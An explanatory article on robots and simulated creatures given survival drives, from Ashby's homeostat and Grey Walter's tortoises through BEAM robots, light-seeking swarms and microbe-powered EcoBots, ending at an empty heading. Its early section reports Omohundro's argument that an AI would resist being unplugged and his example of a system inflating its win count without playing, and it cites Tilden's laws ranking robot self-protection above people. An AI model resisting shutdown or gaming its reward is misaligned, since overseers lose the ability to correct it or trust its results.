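# Survival drives built on purpose: what energy-autonomous robots and artificial life experiments show

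## What a built-in survival drive is and how it can be built

A survival drive is a mechanism that a designer builds into a machine or simulated creature to make it act to keep itself running. Robots with such a drive look for light, food or a charger, while simulated creatures look for energy or for time on the processor that runs them. Researchers have built such systems since the mid-twentieth century, at first to study how brains and animals work. Later they also built them to make robots that could operate far from people, or to get complex behaviour from a simulation without programming it by hand. The term also covers cases in which no individual has anything like a drive, but the designer has set up the system so that only individuals that keep running remain.

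Checking whether a system has survived requires a definition of survival. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who wanted to explain how a brain could be a machine and still adapt, gave a useful one in *Design for a Brain* (1952). He noted that a man can lose three inches of hair without consequence, but a drop in systolic blood pressure from 120 to 30 millimetres of mercury will soon kill him. He called quantities "essential variables" if they closely affect survival and a failure in one leads to failures in the others. For example, once a rat's pulse stops, its breathing stops and its temperature falls to that of the room. By this definition, an animal survives as long as its behaviour takes none of these variables outside given limits.

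The equivalent in a machine is a viability variable, an internal quantity such as battery charge that must stay within limits or the system stops or dies. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a person can recharge a robot with a flat battery and it will carry on as before. A robot's death is therefore usually a rule of the experiment rather than a fact about the hardware.

Energy autonomy, a robot's ability to get its own energy from its surroundings without human help, is separate from a survival drive. *Robots and autonomy*, from a University of the West of England team that builds robots powered by microbes digesting food, sets a demanding standard for it. A truly autonomous robot has to convert natural raw materials into energy and manage its reserves and waste. A solar-powered weather station that does nothing to get more sun has energy autonomy but no survival drive. A robot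 that goes to a mains charger when it runs low has the drive, but it isn't energy-autonomous because people installed the charger and pay for the electricity.

### Staying in operation for the sake of another goal

A machine might also act to keep itself running even if nobody gave it a survival drive. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves. Omohundro (2013), *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win if it is unplugged, so preventing that becomes a subgoal.

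This is instrumental self-preservation, acting to stay in operation because another goal requires it. The word "drive" can be confusing here because Omohundro uses it for any tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. That is close to the opposite of a mechanism a designer installs on purpose.

The distinction determines what counts as evidence for Omohundro's argument. He assumes that a system picks whatever actions best serve its goal, and deduces that it will protect itself. A robot that looks for a charger because engineers built it to do so doesn't support that deduction. In an intermediate case, an experimenter gives a robot a battery that runs down but rewards it only for something else, such as driving fast. If the robot learns to recharge, it does so because recharging serves that other goal, so the experiment is a small test of the instrumental argument.

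### Four ways to build the drive

Builders have used four methods, which differ mainly in how much of the behaviour the designer writes down.

A wired reflex is a fixed connection from sensor to motor that keeps the machine supplied with energy. A photocell that steers a solar-powered robot towards light is enough, and the machine needs no part that registers a lack of energy. The robot builder Mark Tilden later based a design philosophy on such machines, with three laws that put a robot's own survival first. A designer who fully understands each reflex may still fail to predict how two of them will act together or how they will act in a room with a mirror.

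A hand-written motivational rule adds an explicit condition that makes the robot leave its current task and go to the charger when its battery falls below a set level, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. The designer now has to decide which need takes priority when two conflict. Surprises tend to come when the robot follows the rule exactly and the result is still bad, for instance because another robot is already on the charger or the set level leaves too little charge for the trip.

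Selection by death and reproduction relies on artificial evolution. An experimenter starts with a population of programs or robot controllers that differ from one another, copies some of them with small random changes, discards the rest, and repeats this for many generations. Often a fitness function decides which ones to copy. This is a score that the experimenter calculates for each individual, say the distance it travelled. But a survival drive can arise with no score at all. In a simulated world where moving costs energy, eating restores it, and a creature splits in two once it has enough, the creatures that find food leave descendants and the others vanish. (Some experimenters use a minimal criterion instead, under which every individual that meets a threshold may reproduce.)

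Here the designer sets the conditions but writes none of the behaviour, so many different behaviours can emerge. Anything that keeps a lineage going will spread, including the use of an energy loophole, a flaw in the simulation's rules that gives creatures unintended energy. Selection favours survival only to the extent that surviving helps a creature copy itself, so a creature that dies young after leaving many offspring counts as a success.

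The remaining method is a reward signal. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. To build a survival drive, the designer can give the agent one point for every time step it stays alive, or use a homeostatic reward, which rewards the agent for bringing a viability variable closer to a set point, so that too much counts against it as well as too little. The designer chooses what to reward but not how the agent earns it. If the reward doesn't match what the designer intended, training still favors whatever earns more reward. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, pointed out that a chess robot whose goal is to make its internal count of wins as large as possible can increase the count without playing.

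Selection and reward matter most for open-ended training, in which researchers want new and more complex behaviour to keep appearing, rather than mastery of a fixed task. Survival looks well suited to this because an agent never finishes staying alive, and other survivors keep changing what that requires. This also means the designers have little idea in advance what behaviour they will get.

To judge an experiment as evidence, a reader needs to know what the designers built in, what they expected, what happened, and whether anyone measured the result or only reported it. Behaviour is unintended if the designers neither specified nor expected it, whether it is harmful, harmless or useful. What they expected is hard to establish, because designers mostly write their accounts after the experiment.

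### The homeostat

Ashby's own machine, the homeostat, had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and no battery to keep charged. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* dates it to the 1940s. Each unit sent the other three a current that depended on how far its magnet had swung from the centre. Depending on how the connections were set, the magnets either settled in the middle and resisted a push, or swung all the way to the side as each movement drove the next.

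Ashby then added a stepping switch to each unit. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the switch moved to its next position, which changed the connections to values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The machine kept stepping until the magnets stayed put. Its four switches had twenty-five positions each, which gave 390,625 combinations. In one trace of a single unit, the operator reversed a connection by hand, and the first new setting restored stability. After a second reversal, three settings failed before the fourth restored stability.

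Ashby compared this with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, an ordinary automatic pilot will increase every roll until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll, but only until the roll was large enough to trigger a change of settings.

Ashby thought of a more interesting test only after the machine was complete. The operator joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could move only together. The homeostat became unstable, stepped through some settings and became stable again. The new settings depended on the fibre, and the machine became unstable again when the operator removed it. Nobody had specified those settings, but Ashby's theory predicted that the machine would find a stable combination, so the result does not quite count as unintended behaviour. The traces count as measurement, but of a very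 small system in which the magnet angles stood in for essential variables and nothing could run out of energy. Ashby compared the process to natural selection, with unstable arrangements eliminating themselves inside one machine.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, built machines that did have a battery to keep charged. The tortoise was a three-wheeled robot under a shell. Walter (1953) called it "a model of elementary reflex behaviour" in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*. It had two sensors, two motors, and two amplifying valves in place of nerve cells. In the dark, one motor turned the front wheel and the photocell above it round and round. Moderate light stopped the turning, so the tortoise drove towards the light. Strong light started the turning again at half speed, and the tortoise swerved away.

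Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), explains that the circuit's amplification fell as the battery ran down, so a lamp that repelled a freshly charged tortoise should no longer repel a depleted one. Walter used this effect for recharging by putting a 20-watt lamp and a charger inside a hutch. A tortoise low on charge would move up to the lamp, the charger would hold it still until the battery was full, and the light would then drive it out. The low battery itself changed the tortoise's response to light, without any part of the circuit comparing the charge with a set level.

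The design is elegant, but Holland found no record in the institute's archive that the full cycle ever succeeded, although a 1950 BBC newsreel presented it as something that Elsie, the second tortoise, routinely did. Holland judges that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for the newsreel shot of Elsie heading straight for the hutch. Walter conceded that most of the tortoises, if left to themselves, "would perish by the wayside". After the lamp set the first hutch on fire, the replacement hutch had a new lamp but no charger.

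According to *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), on David Buckley's website, nobody saw the low-battery effect in a restored tortoise, and the replicas have not achieved it either, though they may only need some fine adjustment. The explanation for the effect is also uncertain. A 1951 article by K. H. Fletcher, which *Grey Walter's Tortoises* reprints in part, attributes it to a battery too weak to run the steering motor. The archive does contain long-exposure photographs of Elsie, carrying a candle, finding the way into the hutch from two different starting points. These show that the attraction to light was real, but the recharging cycle is a claim about what the machine should have done.

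The tortoises also did harmless things that Walter had not planned. He had connected a small lamp to the steering motor to show when the motor was on, and a tortoise in front of a mirror flickered and jigged. When the photocell detected the lamp's reflection, the lamp switched off, and the darkness then switched the lamp on again. Walter wrote that a biologist who saw an animal do this would be justified in crediting it with self-recognition. Holland is more cautious, because the surviving photograph shows a track quite unlike the one Walter drew, and the candle on Elsie's back was far brighter than the lamp. Tortoises heading for a light also pushed small obstacles aside and sometimes seemed to arrange them neatly against the wall.

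### The Johns Hopkins Beast

Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland instead gave their robot an explicit rule. *The Mobile Automaton*, a 1962 note from the laboratory, describes a machine with two "survival mechanisms", one for replenishing its energy and one for coping with obstacles. The robot felt its way along the laboratory's corridors with an arm that touched the wall. When its charge fell to a set level, it tried the next electrical socket it came to, which it recognised by the outline of the cover plate. It pushed in two prongs and stayed until a meter showed enough charge, or moved on if the socket was dead. Seventeen on-off inputs determined the six on-off outputs that controlled all its actions.

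The laboratory reported that this machine ran on its own for as long as 21 hours, recharging about 25 times from four sockets, or roughly once every fifty minutes. This count, made by the people who ran the test, is much better evidence of a complete cycle of running down and recharging than anything in the tortoise archive. The machine was probably the one the staff called Ferdinand, the smaller of two.

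They called its successor, Mod II, the Beast. It had no computer, only transistor circuits. Moravec (1998), in *Hopkins Beast*, notes that the engineers later added a photocell system so that it could find sockets from a distance. Hall (1964), in *Machine 'Thinks' for Itself*, reported that its sole purpose was to survive, and that it had run for more than 400 hours and spent over three quarters of that time feeding.

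*A Visit With Mod II* describes a *Mechanix Illustrated* writer's visit in the same year. The writer watched the Beast plug itself in and left, expecting the charge to take about forty minutes, but returned to find that it had quit early and was stopping, starting and switching between behaviours oddly. It tended to "go berserk" after charging because its circuits heated up. Charging therefore kept the machine running but also disrupted its control for a while, though the only account is a journalist's and gives no measurements. The visit also revealed that staff had stepped in during the survival tests, taking the Beast off its socket on the Friday, wheeling it to the workshop to finish charging, and putting it back at the same socket on the Monday.

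## Solar-powered robots: BEAM machines and light-eating robot colonies

The Johns Hopkins robots could recharge only in a building with the right electrical sockets. Around 1990 Mark Tilden, then at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, began building much smaller robots that mostly ran on light. He called the approach BEAM, for biology, electronics, aesthetics and mechanics, and promoted it through a robot "Olympics" that beginners could enter. By 1993 he had built nearly forty machines, most of them smaller than a telephone, and had so far used no processors.

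### Tilden's laws

Tilden (1993), in *The Evolution of Functional Robo-Ecologies*, gave the robots three laws. A robot must protect its existence "at all costs", get and keep access to a power source, and continually search for better ones. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must not harm people, must obey people unless this would harm someone, and may protect themselves only when this breaks neither rule. Tilden wrote that Asimov's laws make good fiction but "lousy robots", and his own laws put self-protection first and do not mention people.

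These laws are goals for the builder, who has to find wiring that achieves them; no circuit in a BEAM robot represents them. Tilden later reworked them with Brosl Hasslacher, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, into something more like a specification. According to Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it requires the machine to protect its existence, take in more energy than it uses, and show directed motion. An engineer can check at least the energy requirement with a meter.

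Tilden had moved to Los Alamos by then. *Autonomous Biomorphic Robots as Platforms for Sensors* (Tilden, Hasslacher and colleagues, 1996) described a strategy that reverses the usual order of design. The builder first makes creatures that have "no purpose, but to survive", and gives them a job once they can survive. For example, a solar robot that moves around an apartment looking for light can push a small brush to dust the floor.

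The Christian Science Monitor's *This Is Not Your Father's Robot* reported in 1998 that dozens of Tilden's robots were cleaning floors and killing flies in his house. But a robot's job can also conflict with its survival. The laboratory hoped to use such robots to clear explosives, and the newspaper reported that Tilden had built one that found an unexploded mine and stepped on it, which seems to violate the first law.

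### The solar engine

A small solar cell gives too little power to run most motors directly. Tilden (1997), in *The Design of "Living" Biomech Machines*, specified a cell of a little over two volts and two milliamps, which is about four thousandths of a watt. His "solar engine" stores this trickle and spends it in bursts:

1. The cell slowly charges a capacitor, while the rest of the circuit draws almost no current.
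2. At a certain voltage a Zener diode, which blocks current below a threshold, starts to conduct and turns on a transistor.
3. This transistor turns on another, which connects the capacitor to the motor. The two transistors keep each other on, so the motor goes on running as the voltage drops.
4. Once the capacitor is nearly empty, both transistors turn off and charging starts again.

(EcoBot, a later robot powered by microbes, also stores energy and moves in bursts.)

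In bright light the capacitor fills quickly and the robot moves often. In shade it sits still for longer, and in the dark it stops until the light comes back. Running out of energy is part of its normal cycle, and it recovers without help. A solar robot stops for good when it breaks down or gets stuck where it can't reach light. Tilden and Hasslacher wrote that their machines "live" until a failure of strategy or structure leaves them immobile.

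A robot with this engine has a survival drive only if the builder also makes its direction depend on the light. The "solarollers" raced at the BEAM games, for example, are simple solar-powered cars that only need to go forwards, so they will drive out of the sunlight as readily as into it.

### Nervous networks and steering

Tilden's walking robots do this with what he called a nervous network, a set of circuits that pass pulses to one another after a delay. His patent, *Adaptive robotic nervous systems and control circuits therefor*, describes a four-legged version. Each delay circuit consists of a capacitor, a resistor and an inverter, a common chip element whose output is high when its input is low, and vice versa. The capacitor and resistor determine the delay, which is between a quarter of a second and a second with the values in the patent.

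Four of these circuits form a closed loop, and a pulse circulates around it. As the pulse passes each point in the loop, it starts a side chain of four more delay circuits, which moves one leg. As a pulse goes down the side chain, the motors push the leg back, lift it, swing it forward and put it down. The pulse in the side chain then dies out, and the leg stays still until the loop triggers it again.

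The loop corrects its own timing. When the robot turns on, all the circuits fire at once, which would jumble the leg movements. But if a new pulse reaches a circuit that is still delaying an earlier one, the circuit passes the earlier pulse on immediately. Two pulses therefore can't stay in neighbouring circuits, so a loop of *n* circuits (for even *n*) holds at most *n*/2 pulses, and the four-circuit loop settles to two.

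The robot steers by changing the delays. A sensor's voltage can make a circuit pass its pulse on sooner or later, so the legs on one side move for longer than those on the other and the robot curves. If the builder connects two light sensors so that the legs on the darker side take longer strides, the robot turns towards the light. This is a wired reflex like the one in Grey Walter's tortoises, and it requires no map of the room or estimate of the lamp's position.

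In the later machines the load on the motors also affected the timing, so an obstacle that blocked a leg changed the rhythm of the whole circuit. Tilden and Hasslacher explained the result with a standard equation for two coupled oscillators, the circle map:

θ′ = θ + Ω − (*k*/2π) sin(2πθ)

θ is the position of one oscillator in its cycle each time the other completes a cycle, and θ′ is its position one cycle later. Ω is the ratio of their natural frequencies, and *k* is the strength of the coupling between them. With no coupling, the two keep their own frequencies. As *k* rises towards 1, they lock into shared rhythms, such as two beats of one to every three of the other, over wider ranges of Ω. When *k* exceeds 1, these ranges overlap and the motion can become chaotic.

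In this account, a gait is a locked rhythm. An obstacle disturbs the coupling enough to push the circuit into a different rhythm, and the robot then looks as if it is trying something else. The explanation is plausible but far from a tested model of a particular robot. Tilden and Hasslacher called the technology a "Black Art" and thought it difficult, if not impossible, to write out a robot's equations of motion.

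### What the BEAM robots did

By 1997 Tilden had built over 200 machines of 35 "species", his word for distinct designs. Some had run continuously for more than seven years, and as few as 12 transistors could control a capable insect-like walker. Anyone can check the transistor count against the circuit diagram, but the seven-year figure is Tilden's own report, and he didn't say how many of the 200 had failed, how soon, or how often he had repaired the others.

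The robots did much worse in the desert. Tilden and colleagues took six of them to the Yuma Test Range, where temperatures near the ground were 125 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit. The heat degraded the solar cells, which nobody had anticipated, and every solar-powered robot failed. The simpler machines also dug themselves into the sand or caught their feet between rocks, and the robot that walked best on rough ground ran on a battery. Replacing the cells would fix the immediate fault, but the light-seeking reflex would still tend to keep an overheating robot in the sun, and nothing in the wiring would send it into the shade.

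The best-known descriptions of BEAM behaviour are of robots indoors. *Redefining Robots* (Trachtman, 2000) describes a visit to Tilden's laboratory, where several kinds of solar-powered robot were kept in a large sandbox by the window. They lay still in the sun, got up for short, random walks and then went still again. One was walking in a straight line when it suddenly veered off. Tilden, who built it, admitted that he didn't know what had just happened inside it.

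The lizard-like basking is a result of how the solar engine works. A robot that has to fill a capacitor before each burst of movement will alternate between sitting in the light and walking, whether or not it has any tendency to seek light. The sudden turn is a better candidate for unintended behaviour because the builder couldn't explain it, but it might have been a response to something in the sandbox or just electrical noise.

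Trachtman also watched Tilden test a battery-powered walker, Walkman 1.5, by putting one of its hind legs into the hole in a roll of tape. The trapped leg began to lift higher and more slowly while the free hind leg took quick little steps, until the trapped leg cleared the rim. Tilden put it back, and the robot got free on its third lift. He said that it escaped faster on a repeat "two out of three times", and attributed this to a short memory, in which the electrical waves in the circuit keep their shape for a while after the disturbance ends.

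Nobody programmed the escape, and the load on the motors plausibly explains it. It is much less certain that the robot remembered how to escape. If it remembered nothing and each escape took a random amount of time, the repeat would still be faster about half the time. It would take several dozen trials to distinguish a robot that is faster on the repeat two-thirds of the time from one that is faster half the time, and Trachtman describes only two escapes. Tilden could also have drained the circuit between attempts to see whether the repeat was still faster.

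Tilden wrote that cooperation among autonomous, goal-seeking machines might be "inevitable under low-stress circumstances", but he described no instance of it and didn't say how he judged stress. He also reported that purposeless robots are hard to build, because even the silliest self-contained mechanism will find a useful niche if it has enough time in its surroundings. This is very hard to test, because any machine that moves will end up doing something, and an observer looking for a niche can usually name one afterwards.

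None of these observations had controls. Tilden didn't compare his light-seekers with identical robots whose light sensors were disconnected, or count how often robots helped or hindered one another. The robots would also have been hard for anyone else to test. Tilden told Pransky, an editor at a robotics journal, in a later interview that the results from his analog robots were "hardly repeatable for mass manufacturing" because the robots needed so much tuning, so he used digital controllers in the toy robots he designed for sale.

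### Fifty robots on a floor of light

Physicists at Chongqing University and Princeton, working with other groups, have since built a colony of light-seeking robots that they could track individually. In *Emergent Field-Driven Robot Swarm States*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2021) put 50 wheeled robots, each 65 millimetres across, on a floor of LEDs four metres square. The floor dimmed under each robot and gradually brightened again after it left. The light stands in for food but doesn't power the robots, which only measure it with four sensors on their undersides.

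Two equations describe the set-up. The brightness *I* at each point of the floor changes according to

∂*I*/∂*t* = (*I*₀ − *I*)/τ − Σ *k* exp(−*d*²/2σ²)

and stops falling when it reaches zero. *I*₀ is the brightness with no robots about, and τ is the time the light takes to recover. The sum runs over all the robots. Each one removes light at a rate *k* directly underneath it, and less at a greater distance *d*, with σ as the width of the dimmed patch. The other equation gives a robot's velocity:

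**v** = κ∇*I*

A robot moves in the direction where light increases fastest, and it moves faster where the increase is steeper. The constant κ is its sensitivity to this increase. Nothing else makes the robot move, so it stops almost at once if the light across the floor becomes uniform.

Even a single robot moves on an evenly lit floor, although this rule suggests it should stay put because no direction is brighter than any other. The robot darkens a round patch beneath itself, and small rounding errors in its sensors make one side of the patch look brighter, so it moves that way. The patch is then mostly behind it, so the light ahead really is brighter and the robot keeps going.

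If the floor ahead dims only gradually, the shadow behind a robot can outweigh the slope in brightness and send the robot into dimmer areas, even though its only rule is to move towards more light. Wang and colleagues calculated that the steepest slope the shadow can overcome is roughly 0.35 *k*τ/σ, so a robot can travel further the wrong way if it consumes more or the floor recovers more slowly. These trips are useful because a robot that could only move towards brighter light would get stuck on the first small bright spot it reached.

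With many robots, the shadows also keep them apart. The robots in this experiment had no sensors for detecting one another and no rule for avoiding collisions. But the designers programmed them to move toward light and programmed the floor to dim near each robot, so the robots turned away from one another.

To see how the robots behaved when crowded, the experimenters lit only a circle of the floor and slowly shrank it. At first the robots wandered and swerved away from one another, like atoms in a gas. As space ran short, each settled into a patch with six neighbours around it. Together they formed a honeycomb pattern like a crystal, though they weren't touching. When the circle shrank further, the pattern broke up and the robots moved around one another like atoms in a liquid. Finally they came into contact and jammed in a disordered arrangement, like the atoms in glass.

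Oddly, squeezing a crystal melts it. This happens because the dimmed patches begin to overlap, which leaves the whole floor more evenly dark. The differences in brightness that held each robot in place become weak enough for the robot to move against them and cross.

Wang and colleagues backed these comparisons with measurements. They tested for a honeycomb by averaging exp(6*i*θ) over each robot's neighbours, where θ is the neighbour's direction. The size of this average is 1 when six neighbours stand at the corners of a regular hexagon, and small when they stand at random. They also measured the robots' speeds and how long each robot stayed near one spot. In the crystal, the order was high, and the robots moved slowly and stayed in place for a long time. When it melted, the order fell, and the robots moved faster and stayed in place for less time, as one would expect of a liquid. The terms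 "crystal" and "liquid" therefore rest on measurements as well as on how the crowd looked from above, which is much stronger evidence than anything from Tilden's sandbox.

The robots could also freeze when they were far apart. If the light recovered too slowly or the circle shrank too fast, they blackened the whole floor and all movement stopped. Each robot had followed its rule correctly, but its individual drive did nothing to protect the light they all depended on.

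Emergent behaviour can still be predicted or intended. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) defines it as an ordered pattern that no individual robot's program contains and no central controller prescribes. The repulsion and the crowd states fit that definition, but anyone who knows that the robots dim the floor can predict the repulsion, and the experimenters were looking for collective states when they shrank the circle. The direct jump from gas to frozen darkness is the strongest candidate for a surprise, since Wang and colleagues knew of no other system of self-moving particles that does it.

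Other physicists saw the experiment as a promising tool. In *Robot Foragers*, a news article in *Physics*, Sriram Ramaswamy of the Indian Institute of Science credits it with a clever and simple way to control both grazing and regrowth. Researchers have since used similar states in a light-guided swarm, described in *A Unified Stochastic Mechanism Underlying Collective Behavior in Ants, Physical Systems* (2025). The robots moved an object towards a light source while those in lit areas behaved like a gas and those in the dark like a liquid.

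### Robots that die, revive and breed

In the 2021 experiment, nothing happened to a robot that failed to find light. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2022) added death and inheritance in *Robots as models of evolving systems*, again using 50 robots on a similar floor. This experiment had no fitness function. A robot's genes spread if it stayed alive and met dead robots, so selection occurred through death and reproduction in physical robots.

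The floor now supplied red, green and blue light as three separate foods. Each robot carried six genes, two for each colour, as a person carries two copies of most genes. A gene was one byte. One bit made it dominant (switched on) or recessive (switched off), and the other seven gave a number from 0 to 127. A robot calculated its sensitivity to red by adding up the numbers of its dominant red genes and dividing by 254, the highest possible total. It then moved towards brighter red in proportion to that sensitivity, and did the same for green and blue. A robot with no dominant genes couldn't move or eat, and died even on a white floor.

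A robot died and lost its genes if it failed to escape from a patch it had used up. It stayed there until two different living robots had come by and each had copied half of its own genome to the dead robot by infrared signal. The dead robot then came back to life as their offspring. Donation was a fixed rule, though the designers called it a form of altruism. The genes controlled only sensitivity to colour, so evolution could not produce a robot that didn't donate.

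They also made a shortage of light speed up mutation, modelling this on stressed living cells. The dimmer a colour was at a robot's position, the faster the genes for that colour mutated. A robot stuck in the dark with poor genes therefore had more chances to mutate a better one before it died.

A simplified theory told the experimenters which settings to try. If mutations occur at a rate *r*ₘ, breeding occurs at a rate *r*_b, and a robot with bad genes takes a time *t* to die, then the surviving share of the population on an unchanging white floor is roughly

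*S* ≈ 1 − *A* exp(−*Bc*ₘ) · *c*ₘ/*c*_b

where *c*ₘ = *r*ₘ*t*, *c*_b = *r*_b*t*, and *A* and *B* are constants. Survival is high when mutation is very rare, because good genes stay good. It is also high when mutation is very fast, because a robot with bad genes usually gets good ones again before it dies. Survival is lowest at *c*ₘ = 1/*B*, where mutations are frequent enough to ruin good genes and too slow to repair bad ones. Wang and colleagues called this the "mutation meltdown valley".

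They then ran the colony on three kinds of floor at different mutation rates:

- On a constant white floor, survival fell to near-extinction at a middling mutation rate, as the theory predicted.
- On a floor that cycled evenly through red, green and blue, a colony could persist, but the range of dangerous mutation rates was wider.
- On a floor of scattered patches that changed at random in place and time, the dangerous range was wider still, and the colony did best with the basic mutation rate set to zero.

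The randomly changing floor was also the only one on which the robots lost genetic diversity. Wang and colleagues sorted the living robots into seven types by the colours they had dominant genes for (red only, red and green, and so on) and calculated the Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

with *p* as the share of each type. *H* is zero if all the robots are of one type, and ln 7, or about 1.95, if the seven types are equally common. On the white and cycling floors it showed essentially no net change over time, whatever the mutation rate. On the random floor it fell, and colonies that ended with less diversity also had fewer survivors. As Physics Today's *Evolving robots could optimize chemotherapy* (2022) points out, the theory had not predicted this.

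Random change was hardest to survive, probably for three reasons. Genes that worked last time will work again when the colours follow a cycle, but when the patches change at random, a robot's success in one place is a poor guide to where it should go next, and the patch it is heading for may vanish. The patches also separate the robots. A dead robot needs visits from two donors, and Wang and colleagues note that isolated robots can go too long without exchanging genes. The mutation rule probably reduced survival too, because every robot caught in the dark began to mutate its genes for the colours it was missing, including genes that would have been useful a little later.

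The loss of diversity is a less convincing cause. Wang and colleagues connect low diversity with low survival, and *Physics Today* describes the robots as having become less adaptable. But in a colony of at most 50 robots, heavy losses will by themselves remove some of the seven types, so low diversity could as easily be a result of the deaths as a cause. Other groups can't easily check this, because Wang and colleagues write in their data statement that there are "no data underlying this work", even though they plot survival and diversity over time.

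One plainly unintended result came from the hardware. The floor's LEDs didn't give pure colours, and a robot's blue sensor, for example, also picked up some green. Robots therefore responded to light they could neither eat nor use, and they didn't always die on a floor of the wrong colour. On the random floor, this discouraged robots from chasing patches that were about to disappear, but it could also leave them stranded away from possible mates.

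Wang and colleagues thought of the robots as cancer cells from the start, and of the changing floor as chemotherapy. They suggest that giving several drugs at random times might work better than giving one drug on a regular schedule, because fast-mutating cells, like fast-mutating robots, should cope badly with change they can't track. They acknowledge that the random floor was abstract, and that a closer model would need to resemble a solid tumour, with stress arriving from the outside edge.

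## Robots that digest their food: SlugBot, EcoBot and their successors

A robot in a sewer, deep under water or in a field at night can get little power from light. Researchers have tried to build robots for such places that run on food, including sugar, slugs, dead flies and sewage. These robots have to get the food, break it down and dispose of what remains. Most get so little power from digestion that they stand still nearly all the time.

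### How a microbial fuel cell works

Most of these robots use microbial fuel cells, which draw electricity directly from living bacteria. Each cell has two compartments with a membrane between them. Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, in *Artificial symbiosis*, describe how food becomes current:

1. Bacteria in a compartment without oxygen break down the food, which releases electrons and hydrogen ions.
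2. Some of the electrons reach an electrode, the anode. Certain bacteria pass them on by touching it, while others release chemicals, such as sulphide, that carry the electrons across.
3. The electrons flow through a wire to the other electrode, the cathode, and drive whatever the builder has connected along the way.
4. The hydrogen ions pass through the membrane and meet the electrons at the cathode, where they combine with oxygen from the air to form water.
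5. Carbon dioxide, dead bacteria and anything the living ones can't digest remain as waste.

The bacteria use most of the energy to stay alive, so the robot gets only a small part of it. Early versions also needed synthetic chemicals to carry electrons, and many used ferricyanide at the cathode instead of oxygen. Ferricyanide gives more power at first, but the reaction uses it up and a robot can't find more in its surroundings.

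### Gastrobot and SlugBot

The first robot to run on bacteria was partly inspired by a brewing accident. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Living Off the Land*, a graduate student at the University of South Florida forgot to vent some home-made beer in 1996, and the bottles blew up. Stuart Wilkinson, a roboticist there, heard about it and thought of using gas from yeast to drive a robot's wheels. But a useful robot also needs electricity for its computers and sensors, so Wilkinson turned to microbial fuel cells instead.

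The resulting "gastrobot", which Wilkinson called both Gastronome and Chew Chew, was a train about a metre long with *E. coli* in its stomach. Discover's *It's an Eating Machine, and that's a Compliment* reported that three sugar cubes took 18 hours to digest and gave 15 minutes of power, or 72 minutes of digestion for every minute of running. According to MIT Technology Review (2001), the fuel cell charged a battery that ran the motor. The magazine added that waste would eventually build up inside the robot if it ate plants or meat, because nobody had perfected a way to remove it. The train had no survival drive, since it ran around a track and Wilkinson supplied the sugar by hand.

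In *SlugBot*, Kelly and Melhuish (2001) of the University of the West of England in Bristol worked on hunting first. They chose slugs as prey because slugs are slow, have no shell and are pests, and a field of winter wheat can hold up to 200 per square metre. Carrying a digester over soft ground would use too much energy, so they planned for the robots to take their catch to a fixed station, which would ferment the slugs into gas, turn the gas into electricity and recharge the robots.

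The Intelligent Autonomous Systems Lab's *Towards True Robot Autonomy* explains how the robot recognised its prey. Under red light, a slug looks bright and the plants around it look dark. To tell slugs from stones, which also look bright, the program drew a square around the largest bright patch, with sides as long as the patch, and calculated how much of the square was bright. A stretched-out slug fills much less of the square than a round stone does.

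By May 2001 the prototype could "almost collect slugs" in the laboratory, though the slug was plastic and the robot could not navigate back to a digester. The Intelligent Autonomous Systems Lab's *SlugBot* adds that the gripper couldn't pick up anything lying in a deep dip in the ground. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* later reported that the arm caught slugs perfectly well and that the project failed because the gas system would never have produced enough energy. The laboratory's own pages are probably the better guide to the arm because they date from the time. Melhuish also told Smithsonian Magazine that the microbes would need some starch or "the odd leaf" to cope with so much meat.

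SlugBot was designed to have a survival drive, but it never completed the cycle of hunting, digesting and recharging, so it provides no evidence of what such a drive leads to.

### EcoBot-I and EcoBot-II

The Bristol team next built a robot that carried its digestion on board. Ieropoulos, Greenman and Melhuish (2003), in *Imitating Metabolism*, described EcoBot-I, which had eight fuel cells running on sugar. The cells charged six capacitors, which drove two motors in bursts, much as in Tilden's solar engine. Two light sensors steered the robot towards a lamp.

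The Intelligent Autonomous Systems Lab's *EcoBot I* reports that the robot covered 80 centimetres in 20 minutes. It travelled at 1.7 centimetres a second when moving, so it must have moved for only about 47 seconds of that time. Ieropoulos told The Engineer that the team wanted the robot to run out of energy on the way, stop while the bacteria produced more, and then carry on. The magazine also reported that EcoBot-I eventually poisoned itself with its own by-products.

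EcoBot-II was a 780-gram disc, 27 centimetres across, that ran on raw food and took its oxygen from the air. Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006), in *Energetically autonomous robots*, stocked its eight cells with a mixture of bacteria from sewage sludge, which can digest many more foods than a single species. They tried sugar, pieces of rotten peach and dead flies, one fly in each cell. In each burst of activity the robot rolled a short way towards a lamp, measured the temperature and sent the reading by radio.

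EcoBot-II, running on flies, took a little over six hours to travel 50 centimetres, or about eight centimetres an hour. EcoBot-I was almost thirty times faster. Ieropoulos and colleagues attribute the slowness to EcoBot-II's extra tasks, but the cathodes also mattered, because the robot covered the same distance on the same fuel in 2.2 hours when the team used ferricyanide.

The team also ran two endurance tests, with the lamp six metres away and no more food after the first eight flies. The robot kept going for 11 days on average and 12 at most, and travelled about two metres.

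However, EcoBot-II did nothing to obtain its own energy. Its only steering behaviour was to approach the lamp, which used energy and brought none in. People supplied the flies, wetted the cathodes with artificial seawater once a day for about the first five days and topped up the bacteria with rainwater. The tests measured how long the robot could run on a meal, and it had no survival drive that could have extended that time.

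### An energy budget for EcoBot-II

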